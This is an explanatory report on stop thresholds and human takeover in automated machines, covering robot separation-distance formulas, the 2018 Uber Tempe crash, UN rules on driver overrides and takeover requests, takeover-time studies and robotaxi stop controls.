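Suppose an industrial dryer is overheating at one check in 1,000. The automatic cut-out misses 1% of overheating cases and gives a false alarm in 5% of normal checks. A worker misses 20% of overheating cases and gives a false alarm in 1% of normal checks. A false alarm costs $2,000.

| Cost of a missed overheating | Expected cost per check, automatic cut-out | Expected cost per check, worker | Better choice |
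|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $101 | $40 | Worker |
| $1 million | $110 | $220 | Automatic cut-out |

The two are equal at about $420,000. The test also covers urgent cases if a late response counts as a miss, so a driver who always recognises the child but brakes too late has a miss rate of 100%.

Having a person and a machine detect hazards together may help less than designers expect. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) measures how well each can tell a real hazard from a harmless scene with d′, the gap in standard deviations between the typical evidence from a hazard and from a harmless scene. Their combined d′ is at most the square root of d′(person)² + d′(machine)². If the person's d′ is 1 and the machine's is 3, their combined d′ is at most 3.16.

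Even that requires the person to adjust to the machine, acting on weaker evidence after an alarm and demanding stronger evidence when no alarm has sounded. Relying on the alarm's silence is sensible if the alarm works, but dangerous if it has failed or engineers have set it to wait before sounding.

Calling remote staff is less of a burden by comparison. At the rate above, a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive 300 km a day would produce about 300 false alarms a day, which would take ten hours of staff time at two minutes each. But even Cruise's staff, who connected within five seconds, would have been too late for most hazards in front of a moving car. When time is short, the car should therefore brake first, and staff can then decide when it may move again.

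A machine can wait for a person's approval before it moves if the delay does no harm. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses a prototype with two robot arms that hold a patient in position for a breast X-ray, which staff cannot do because of the radiation. The arms may move only after the system has verified the patient's posture and the radiographer has approved. Either the patient or the radiographer can stop them, for example by saying "stop". Many of the hazards came from actions at the wrong moment or from people misreading what the system was doing, so the team added requirements that depend less on people acting at the right time.

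### When a stop is no longer allowed

Before each take-off, pilots work out a decision speed, known as V1, above which they must not try to stop. It depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway, the wind and the temperature. If they start to brake by V1, the aircraft can still stop on the runway. Above V1, they continue even if an engine fails, because the aircraft can climb on the remaining power but might run off the end of the runway if they braked.

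Many airlines also raise the threshold for stopping during the take-off run. Up to about 80 or 100 knots, the crew stops for almost any warning. From there to V1, the crew stops only for something serious, such as an engine failure or a fire. This fits the cost rule, because stopping from high speed is more dangerous. The crew has only a second or two to react, so it does the difficult calculation before the aircraft moves.

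A delivery robot crossing a road could have a similar rule. Once it is past the middle, a fault in its lid sensor should no longer stop it, since the far kerb is the nearest safe place. But the rule should apply only to stops that the robot starts itself. ISO requires an emergency stop to work at all times, and a stranger who presses the button mid-crossing may have seen something the robot has not detected, such as a dog's lead caught in a wheel.

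### Keeping robots at a distance from people

Robots that share a workspace with people can use distance as the threshold for stopping. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the robot has to stop before that person can reach it. ISO first published the method in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 moved the formulas into a normative annex, which manufacturers must follow to claim they meet the standard, and linked them more explicitly to the reliability of the control system.

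The protective separation distance, Sp, is the sum of six terms:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

The inputs below come from *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), which used a small robot arm. The person moves towards the robot at 0.8 m/s and the robot towards the person at 0.3 m/s. The robot takes 0.08 seconds to react and 0.15 seconds to stop.

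| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | Distance the person covers until the robot has stopped | 0.8 × (0.08 + 0.15) | 0.184 |
| Sr | Distance the robot covers before it brakes | 0.3 × 0.08 | 0.024 |
| Ss | Distance the robot covers while braking steadily | 0.3 × 0.15 / 2 | 0.023 |
| C | How far a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it | Fixed | 0.080 |
| Zd | Error in the person's measured position | Fixed | 0.020 |
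| Zr | Error in the robot's measured position | Fixed | 0.020 |
| Sp | Total | | 0.35 |

More than half of the total distance comes from the person's movement, so the result depends heavily on the assumed speed. The paper uses 0.8 m/s because the work area was small, but this is half the walking speed designers use for light curtains. At 1.6 m/s the distance grows to 0.53 metres. At 2 m/s, the speed Ding and colleagues give for a reaching arm, it is 0.63 metres.

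Other terms can also be set too optimistically. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* states that the reaction time has to be the worst case, including slow sensor updates and hardware faults. Yet its framework leaves out Ss, the distance the robot travels while braking, because it is meant to slow the robot early enough to avoid stopping. This omission removes only 2 centimetres for the small arm, but a heavy arm that moves at 1.5 m/s and takes half a second to stop would travel 37 centimetres while braking, and someone could be standing within that distance.

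The robot's own position is usually the smallest source of error. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* puts this error at about 0.1 millimetres and treats it as negligible. The error in the person's position is larger because the scanner's resolution is limited.

A robot that could only run at full speed or stop would lose a lot of working time, so many cells slow the robot before stopping it. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. As a person moves from the outer boundary to the inner one, the robot's speed falls linearly from normal to zero. If the boundaries are 1.5 and 0.5 metres from the robot, it runs at half speed when a person is 1 metre away.

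The same paper tracks where people stand, uses this data to propose new zones, and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and floor space. This can show that a zone wastes space, but data from normal working days is little help in predicting where an unexpected visitor will walk, so the minimum distance should still come from the formula.

A controller can also plan the robot's movements to stay within the limit. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes one that continually predicts how close the robot and the person would get if the robot began to stop now, and restricts the robot's movements accordingly. The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant during the stop. The paper relies on the safety margin C to cover the error when it doesn't, so its claim to guarantee compliance holds only if C is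 large enough for a person who stumbles or lunges.

Humanoids complicate the calculation because they can walk towards the person. If a humanoid kept walking at 0.5 m/s throughout its 1.1-second stop, the distance at which it must react would rise from 1.76 to 2.31 metres. Ding and colleagues limit this increase by restricting the robot's route and speed.

Speed and separation monitoring needs no estimate of probability, because the designer assumes that the person is coming straight at the robot. The robot therefore often stops for people who are only walking past. A factory can reduce these stops by painting a walkway on the floor. Reducing them would be much harder on a pavement, which the ISO standard doesn't cover.

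### The Tempe crash of 18 March 2018

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when engineers raise a trigger threshold to limit false alarms. At 9.58 pm, a Volvo that Uber had converted to test its automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. One operator was on board to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The timeline comes from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

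| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | It registers an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second |
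| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at about 63 km/h |

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied whenever avoiding a collision would take very hard or very sudden braking. The delay gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real, or the operator time to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

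After that second, the software braked as hard as Uber allowed if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it only slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. In terms of the cost rule, Uber's engineers treated r as zero unless braking could prevent the crash. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in a system under development, but concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable made the tests more dangerous.

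Removing the delay would not have been enough to prevent the collision, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that, under that limit, the car would still have hit the woman at 50 to 56 km/h if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber later quadrupled the limit, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 36 km/h.

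Earlier, gentler braking would have helped more. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 72 km/h. Braking at 3 m/s², less than half the maximum Uber allowed, would have stopped it in about 67 metres. The software did not brake then because it predicted that the object it had detected, a pedestrian, would stay out of the car's path. It discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Lowering the trigger threshold would not have fixed a risk estimate that was close to zero. But the constant changes of classification were a sign that the estimate was unreliable, and slowing down in response would have had little downside.

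Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency brake while its system was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes were not designed to prioritize one system's commands if the two conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the real results might have been worse. But in a track test by Thatcham Research, a standard car of this model either avoided a dummy or slowed down considerably.

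The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up only one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive driver could have stopped by braking hard about two seconds before impact. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so even an immediate alert would have come too late, and the operator could have prevented the crash only by watching the road herself.

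Some months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely checked the videos that would have shown whether operators were paying attention. After the crash, it restored the second operator, kept Volvo's safety systems on, and phased out action suppression. Uber said false alarms had not increased, which suggests the delay from action suppression may have been unnecessary. However, Uber was by then testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, where fewer things could trigger a false alarm.

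### What a regulator could fix

A company that sets its own trigger threshold bears most of the cost of needless stops but may bear only part of the harm from missed hazards. If it expects to pay $2 million of a $10 million harm, the threshold that is best for the company is five times higher than the one that is best for everybody. A regulator could correct this by setting the threshold itself, prescribing a method for calculating it, or requiring the company to justify its choice.

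A fixed number, like the casualty limits for rocket launches, is easy to understand and hard to relax under commercial pressure. A regulator might require a car to brake whenever the estimated chance of a fatal collision exceeds 1 in 40,000. But a car whose software underestimates risk would meet this rule without being safe, as the car in Tempe would have done until shortly before the crash. The number also needs a precise definition. The definition in the paper by Sun and colleagues implies that a higher threshold makes the robot stop more often, but in the results it makes the robot stop less often. A limit on outcomes, such as the share of staged hazards that the car may miss, would be easier to check than a limit on the software's estimate.

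A fixed method for calculating the threshold lets the threshold vary with the machine. The separation formula requires a short distance between a person and a slow, light robot arm, and a long distance for a fast, heavy one. An inspector can measure most of the inputs with a stopwatch and a tape measure. The decision speed in aviation works the same way. The regulator still has to fix the inputs that companies would be tempted to set in their own favour, above all the speed of the approaching person. No comparable formula exists for a car in city traffic, where the risk depends on what the people around it will do next.

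A duty to justify the threshold would require the company to explain why it chose that level, show how often the machine misses hazards and raises false alarms, and state who acts when time is short. This approach suits software that changes every few weeks, and it would have forced Uber to defend the second in which its car neither braked nor gave an alert. However, it depends on a regulator with the staff and knowledge to reject a bad argument.

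For workplace robots, the separation formula is the best of these options because it already exists and its assumptions are easy to check. For road vehicles, a duty to justify is more realistic, combined with a few fixed rules that don't depend on risk estimates. One rule could be that software must never withhold braking on the assumption that a person will act, unless it has alerted that person in time to do so.

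When the crash happened, submitting a safety self-assessment to NHTSA was voluntary for US companies, and NHTSA did not approve or reject the assessments it received. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make them mandatory and evaluate them. The evaluation matters more than the submission, as Arizona's rules show. The state already required companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare that the cars could bring themselves to a safe state, but it had no process for checking the declarations.

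## Letting a driver take over

A driver may take over a moving car in two situations. Sometimes the driver notices something wrong and brakes or grabs the wheel unprompted, and the car has to interpret that movement correctly. Other times the car reaches the limit of what it can handle and issues a takeover request, and the driver needs enough time to look up, understand the traffic and steer.

Two United Nations regulations cover both situations in the EU, Japan and other places that approve cars under a 1958 UN agreement. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies to Level 2 systems, which the driver has to supervise. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system for roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The system may drive at up to 130 km/h, and the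 driver can watch a film on the car's screen where traffic law allows it.

Governments have amended the Level 2 rules since 2024 and were still revising them in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so some details may differ for the newest models.

### Steering force, pedals and buttons

Many cars measure steering effort with a torsion bar, a short rod in the steering column that twists slightly when the driver turns the wheel against resistance. A sensor converts the twist into a force reading. Ruts in the road or an arm resting on the rim can also twist the bar, so the software needs an input threshold, usually a minimum force that lasts for a minimum time. Braking is easier to interpret because the software can compare the braking the driver requests with the braking it is already applying.

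Under Regulation No. 157, the driver's input takes priority during an override but the system stays on, whereas a deactivation switches the system off.

| Driver's action | Level 2 (Regulation No. 171) | Level 3 (Regulation No. 157) |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the wheel | Overrides the steering; must not take more than 50 newtons | Overrides the steering above a threshold of force and duration, and switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel |
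| Brakes harder than the system | Overrides the speed control, which stays off until the driver does something to resume it | Overrides the speed control; also switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Accelerates | Overrides the speed control, which resumes afterwards | May override the speed control; also switches the system off if it does and the driver is holding the wheel |
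| Uses the off switch | Switches the system off at any time | Switches the system off, with protection against accidental use |
| Uses the indicator | Does not count as an override | Starts a takeover request |

The condition about holding the wheel prevents the car from being left with nobody steering. Suppose a Level 3 driver with both hands off the wheel sees brake lights ahead and stamps on the brake. If braking alone switched the system off, the car would slow hard with no one controlling its direction. Under Regulation No. 157, the driver's braking takes priority, but the system keeps steering and immediately issues a takeover request.

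The off switch works on the same principle. It must always be visible while the system is on, but the driver may have to hold it down, press it twice or press two switches together, and the car must make sure the driver has control of the steering. ISO's single-action rule for emergency stops doesn't apply to this switch, which can turn the system off while the car is still travelling at 120 km/h.

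### Setting the steering threshold

A low threshold lets drivers switch off automated steering by accident. NHTSA analysed 467 crashes in an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. In 111 of them, the car left the road after the driver accidentally disengaged Autosteer, the steering function. NHTSA did not count how often drivers disengaged it by accident and noticed in time, so the risk per accidental disengagement can't be calculated from these figures.

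A high threshold forces the driver to pull hard against the steering motor. If the motor then releases suddenly, the driver will turn the wheel too far. A car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane. If the sudden turn produces a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², the car reaches the lane marking in about three-quarters of a second.

The UNECE limit of 50 newtons is roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag hanging from the steering wheel's rim. Most adults can manage that with one hand, though someone with weak wrists may not. The rules set no minimum force to prevent accidental overrides. GlobalAutoRegs lists a 2020 supplement to an older steering regulation that lets testers measure the force with either the car's internal sensor or an external device such as a steering robot. The external device is the better check, because a test that relies on the car's own sensor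 would not reveal that the sensor is badly calibrated.

For Level 3, the United Nations requires the threshold to vary with the driver's attention but does not set a figure. The car counts drivers as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors, or if their head movements show that they are attending to the driving. A manufacturer might accept 10 newtons for a fifth of a second from a driver who is watching the road, and require 40 newtons for half a second from one who is looking at their lap. A driver who bumped the wheel with a knee during a film would then not trigger an override, while one who had seen a hazard could take over with little force. Cameras misread faces, though, so even a weak driver should be able to meet the higher threshold.

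The car may sometimes block the driver's input altogether. The introduction to Regulation No. 157 says that the driver can always override the system. But a later clause lets the system reduce or suppress any input that it predicts would cause an imminent collision, and another lets it delay deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre. Overruling the driver makes sense when someone wakes suddenly and steers towards a lorry in the next lane. It is harder to defend when the driver is steering away from something the sensors have missed, because the car then blocks the correct action. The first clause also covers braking, where suppression is much harder to justify.

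### When the steering goes off and the speed control stays on

An override can switch off one part of the automation and leave the rest running. This happened on Aeroflot Flight 593, an Airbus A310, on 23 March 1994. The captain let his 15-year-old son sit at the controls, and the boy held the control wheel against the autopilot for about half a minute. The autopilot then released the ailerons, which bank the aircraft, and went on controlling everything else. A light came on, but no alarm sounded. By the time the pilots realised the aircraft was banking, they could not recover it, and all 75 people aboard died.

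Cars can split control in a similar way. For years, according to Tesla's owner's manuals, turning the wheel cancelled Autosteer but left cruise control on. The car keeps its speed and its distance from the car in front, so it feels as if the automation is still driving. Suppose a driver steers around a pothole at 110 km/h, assumes that Autosteer has come back on, and turns to talk to a passenger. If the car is pointing one degree off the line of the road, it crosses the lane marking in about 1.6 seconds.

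Regulation No. 171 allows this split, and its introduction describes it as a temporary drop from Level 2 to Level 1. The regulation also lets the system stay active while the driver makes a small steering correction. This exception is reasonable if the system resumes steering afterwards and the driver can tell that it has. The different rules for the two pedals are also sensible, because a driver who brakes has probably seen a reason to slow down, and a car that sped up again by itself could undo that decision. A driver who accelerates to let someone merge usually wants to return to the old speed.

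The most dangerous combination is steering that stays off after a light touch while the speed control continues and only a small icon shows the change. A loud, distinct sound would help the driver notice. The car could also keep steering until it detects hands on the wheel, which UNECE gives as an example strategy for some overrides. Turning off the speed control at the same time as the steering would remove the ambiguity, but it could make an electric car slow sharply in front of other traffic, so the speed control should fade out.

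The rules are stricter at Level 3. When the driver deactivates the system, the car must not automatically switch to another function that keeps steering or controlling the speed. It may reduce its steering gradually so the driver can get used to the wheel, and emergency braking and stability control stay on.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany and the UK proposed in December 2025 that future automated driving systems be allowed to fall back to assisted driving, and the UN working group has put such transitions on a list for later work. The change would make the handover easier, because the driver would not have to take on steering, speed and traffic all at once. But a driver who has just put down a book would be supervising a car that feels the same as it did a minute earlier, even though it can no longer handle every situation. Until someone shows that drivers notice the difference, the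 present ban on such transitions is the safer rule.

### The takeover request, second by second

A Level 3 car issues a takeover request when it detects a fault, a situation it can't handle, or a driver who has left the seat or unbuckled the belt. The table follows the timetable in Regulation No. 157 for a car travelling at 120 km/h whose driver does not respond.

| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
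|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, shuts off films and games on its screens, and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthens the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel | 133 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights | 333 m |
| About 18 seconds | Comes to rest, if it brakes in its lane at 4 m/s², the most it should normally use | 472 m |

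Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The hazard lights keep flashing, the car stays where it is until the driver moves it, and the driver cannot use the system again until the next engine start. Any system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, so the car may be able to move out of the traffic if the road has a hard shoulder. It normally has to wait three seconds before starting the lane change.

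The driver can end this sequence at any point, with less effort than usual. During a takeover request, holding the wheel is enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive.

The ten seconds are the minimum wait before the car starts to stop, but the driver may have less time than that before reaching a hazard. For a predictable event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before reaching it. For an unexpected event, it issues the request on detection. If a blocked lane comes into view 200 metres ahead at 120 km/h, the driver has six seconds. The regulation therefore requires the car to be able to stop behind a blockage by itself at any permitted operating speed. After a severe failure, the car may start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately.

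A Level 3 car may not immediately detect that its driver has fallen asleep. It counts the driver as available only if at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, have each indicated this in the past 30 seconds. If they haven't, the car gives a warning for up to 15 seconds before it has to issue a takeover request, then waits at least another ten seconds before it begins to stop. At 120 km/h, it could travel 1.8 km in those 55 seconds with nobody awake. That is tolerable only because the car is supposed to manage every situation during that time.

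Level 2 cars have less time, since they can't manage every situation and depend mainly on the driver for safety. If the driver looks away from the road, Regulation No. 171 requires a warning within 5 seconds and a stronger one within another 3. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car must start bringing itself to a safe stop within 10 seconds of the stronger warning. At 120 km/h, the car could travel for up to 18 seconds, or 600 metres, before it starts to stop.

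### How quickly and how well people take over

Researchers have measured takeover times mostly in driving simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reports a mean of about 2.7 seconds across 129 studies. The means for separate experimental conditions had a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. Individual drivers differ more than that, because each mean averages fast and slow drivers together.

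Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a phone or tablet, which they had to put down first. They were also slower after a purely visual request than after a sound or vibration. They were faster if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment or if the situation was urgent. Zhang and colleagues found that the conditions with the slowest averages tended to have the widest spread, so a distraction that adds a second to the mean adds more than a second for the slowest drivers.

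Many takeover experiments give drivers only a few seconds to avoid a crash, which makes them hurry. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) instead asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control on a motorway when they felt ready. The drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds. Some of the slow drivers were probably being careful, and a car that expected everyone to take over in five seconds would have rushed them.

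Rushing a driver can make the takeover worse. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally drove worse. A short takeover time can therefore indicate a poor takeover, in which the driver brakes hard or swerves without checking the next lane.

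A driver who has taken the wheel still needs time to regain steady control. In a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), *Transition to manual*, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. In that time, a car at 120 km/h would travel more than a kilometre.

In *Sleep in highly automated driving*, Wörle, Metz and colleagues (2020) used a takeover request to wake people in a simulator. The participants responded later and handled the situation less well than when they had been awake. A louder alarm can get people to open their eyes sooner without improving their judgement much, because they need time to shake off sleep.

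Simulator results may understate or overstate how well drivers respond to a takeover request. People may take the request less seriously in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt, than they would on a motorway. But volunteers in an experiment expect something to happen within the hour, while an owner who has gone three months without a request has much less reason to be ready for one.

### Why the average driver is the wrong one to design for

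If a car allows exactly the mean takeover time, a large share of drivers will be late. Takeover times have a long tail because they can't be less than zero, but a few drivers take very long. The table uses invented but plausible figures for two groups of drivers. The alert group has a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 2, and the distracted group has a mean of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 4. Takeover times in both groups follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for reaction times.

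| Time the car allows | Alert drivers still not in control | Distracted drivers still not in control |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 38% | 65% |
| 5 seconds | 13% | 36% |
| 10 seconds | 1% | 9% |
| 20 seconds | 0.03% | 1% |

Mean response times differ by only two seconds, but after ten seconds the distracted group has about eight times as many people who haven't responded. If a fleet of 100,000 cars issues one takeover request per car each week, about 1,100 drivers (1.1%) would take longer than ten seconds at the other group's rate, and about 9,000 (9%) would at the distracted group's rate.

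If no more than one distracted driver in 100 may take over too late, the car has to allow 20 seconds, in which it travels 667 metres at 120 km/h. Few sensors can identify a blocked lane that far ahead. The map shows planned events such as exits kilometres in advance, which leaves enough time to alert the driver. For unexpected events, the car has to either cope without the driver or drive slowly enough for its sensors to cover the next 20 seconds of travel, which means at most 45 km/h with a sensor range of 250 metres.

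Even the 20-second figure covers only the moment when drivers take control. It doesn't include the time they need to drive well.

### A crash in which the driver responded quickly

A crash in China shows that a driver's fast response cannot prevent a collision if the warning comes too late. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province with its driver-assistance system on. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead, and the car hit a concrete barrier, killing the three women inside. Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data three days later.

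| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:36:48 | The car warns the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle and starts to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake pedal about a third of the way |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier, after a last recorded speed of about 97 km/h |

The driver took over within about two seconds of the warning, which is faster than the average in the experiments. But the impact came roughly two to four seconds after the warning. Stopping from 116 km/h takes about four seconds of hard braking, not counting reaction time. Steering around the barrier at night, with no chance to look at the road layout first, would have been hard for anyone.

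The brake pedal figure fits the research on rushed takeovers, since a driver who had been watching the car approach the barrier would probably have pressed harder. It is less clear why the driver had not seen the roadworks earlier, because the timeline doesn't record where the driver was looking. The timeline also comes from the manufacturer, which had an interest in showing that its car had given a warning.

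This was a Level 2 system, so the driver was supposed to watch the road throughout. The Level 3 rules would have required the car itself to be able to stop for the blocked lane.

### The new rules for automated driving systems

Regulation No. 157 covers only lane keeping on motorways. At its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts that cover automated driving systems in general, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. According to GlobalAutoRegs, late amendments changed what must happen when the system has to give up driving.

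Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. The global technical regulation (GTR) belongs to a separate 1998 agreement that includes the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries that signed the 1998 agreement are expected to start bringing the GTR into their own rules, but may give notice that they can't.

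The new texts contain fewer fixed numbers than the lane-keeping rules. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Either the system or the user can start the return of control to a person, which is called a deactivation procedure. Before handing over, the system must find that the user is "suitably engaged". The criteria for this include contact with the steering wheel and a gaze directed at the area relevant to driving, wording that governments settled only in May, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

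Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, found gaps in these rules within months. Their proposals, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, are for a meeting in Sydney in October 2026 and would change both texts, but none is law.

The adopted texts do not clearly define when a deactivation procedure begins if the system starts it. Under one proposal, an advance notice such as "You will need to drive in two minutes" would not count as the beginning, so the car could give the fallback user time to finish a sentence, put on shoes and look around before the formal procedure starts. An early message should help the slowest drivers more than a louder alarm would, because they need the most time. But the notice would not oblige the car to suspend films and games, which a separate proposal would suspend only once the procedure begins.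 Manufacturers therefore shouldn't be able to use the notice to postpone the real request to take over.

Another proposal would have the system keep the car safe until the transfer of control is complete, gradually reducing its own steering and braking as the user takes over. This would avoid the sudden release that makes drivers oversteer. If the car began to move unsafely, the system could increase its control again. However, the user and the system would both be steering for several seconds, and a person who swerves around something the sensors have missed might feel the car pull back. The proposal also includes signals to more than one sense throughout the procedure, so the user would at least know that the transfer is not over.

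If the user is still not suitably engaged when the available time runs out, the system would have to end the procedure and bring the car to a safe state, which the texts call a "mitigated risk condition". If the user had started the procedure, the system could carry on driving instead. In either case, it would have to tell the user promptly that the handover had failed and why. Otherwise, a person who has touched the wheel and heard a chime may be mistaken about whether they are now driving.

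The test of engagement would also change. Users would no longer have to touch the wheel, but they would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the transfer. Looking at several relevant areas, such as a mirror and then the road, would count as an appropriate response. Requiring a response is the most valuable change, because a drowsy person can hold a wheel and face forwards.

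For vehicles that don't need a fallback user, the proposals would let someone aboard take over only if the system finds that person available to drive. Without that condition, the adopted wording could suggest that the car must start handing over to anyone who asks.

Changes may take years. The working group plans to produce interim drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A guidance document on applying the current texts could come sooner, with a vote possible in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

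### Whether a fallback user makes the car safer

Critics of relying on a fallback user point out that people are bad at staying ready to take over. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* calls it a recipe for disaster to have a driver monitor a complex machine for long periods and then step in within a split second. A camera can detect where the driver's eyes point, it adds, but not whether the driver is paying attention. UNECE concedes that its own monitoring requirements have the same limitation. ETSC is writing about Level 2, where the driver has a duty to watch the road. A Level 3 driver is allowed to look away, so the loss of awareness should be greater, although the Level 3 car doesn't depend on the driver intervening within a split second.

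The best argument for keeping the fallback user is that without one, the car would often have to stop in a motorway lane. A person who takes over can drive through roadworks, follow a police officer's hand signals or reach the next exit. If the car can stop safely on its own, a takeover request gives it an extra chance to avoid stopping. If the driver responds too slowly, the car stops as it would have without the request.

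The strength of this argument depends on how dangerous stopping is compared with taking over. Suppose a stop in a live lane leads to a serious crash once in 10,000 times, and a takeover within ten seconds once in 100,000. If 9% of drivers don't respond in time and the car then stops, asking the driver first leads to about 1.8 serious crashes per 100,000 events. Stopping without asking leads to 10, so the request is worthwhile even if many drivers are slow.

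The result reverses if takeovers go badly. If drivers who have just looked up from a film crash once in 5,000 takeovers, issuing a request leads to about 19 serious crashes per 100,000 events, nearly twice as many as stopping. If the car can reach a hard shoulder where a stop is as safe as a good takeover, the request adds convenience but no safety. All these rates are invented. The dispute depends on the real ones, which can't be measured by experiments that record only how fast people grab the wheel.

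The argument for the fallback user also assumes that the car can stop without help. A manufacturer may be tempted to spend less on that ability if a person is on board. During work on the guidance document, SAE International objected to wording that linked the required standard of stopping to the presence of a fallback user. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises SAE's correction, under which systems with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe place when they leave the conditions they can handle.

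A fallback user is a reasonable way to avoid unnecessary stops when the car can give plenty of notice and can manage if nobody responds. A fallback user is unsound as the only protection against a hazard a few seconds away, because even a driver who reacts as quickly as the one in Anhui may have no time to do anything useful. One of the October proposals would require the car to bring itself to a safe state, without starting a handover, whenever there is too little time for one.

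## Stop and pull-over controls for passengers in driverless cars

The only override most passengers in driverless taxis have is a request to stop. They cannot take the wheel as a fallback user can, and the software determines where and how soon the car stops. A stop request is therefore much weaker than the emergency stop on a factory machine.

### What riders can press

Operators often change these controls, so each entry in the table has a date. The details come from Waymo's help page *In-car features*, Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) and Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026). Smith's *Comparing Robotaxis*, the source for Apollo Go, describes rides in Wuhan with this robotaxi service, which belongs to the Chinese company Baidu.

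| Operator and date | To end the ride early | In an emergency | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 31 May 2026 | "Pull over" in the phone app, or under the cabin preferences on the car's screen | "Support" on the screen or in the app | Looks for a safe spot to stop, unless the rider cancels |
| Zoox, September 2025 | "Pull Over" at the bottom of the touchscreen beside each seat | A lit call button above each row of seats | Pulls over when conditions are safe, after staff have spoken to the riders to confirm |
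| Tesla Cybercab, 4 September 2026 | "Pull Over" on the touchscreen or in the app | A STOP button on the ceiling, or the door lever pulled all the way up | Pulls over for the button; stops in its lane for the lever, except perhaps at high speed |
| Apollo Go, early 2025 | A new destination in the app | "SOS" on the screen | Seems to offer riders no early stop of their own |

Apollo Go's staff may be able to stop the car, but Smith did not press "SOS" or ask them to. The support agent who answered an ordinary call spoke only Chinese.

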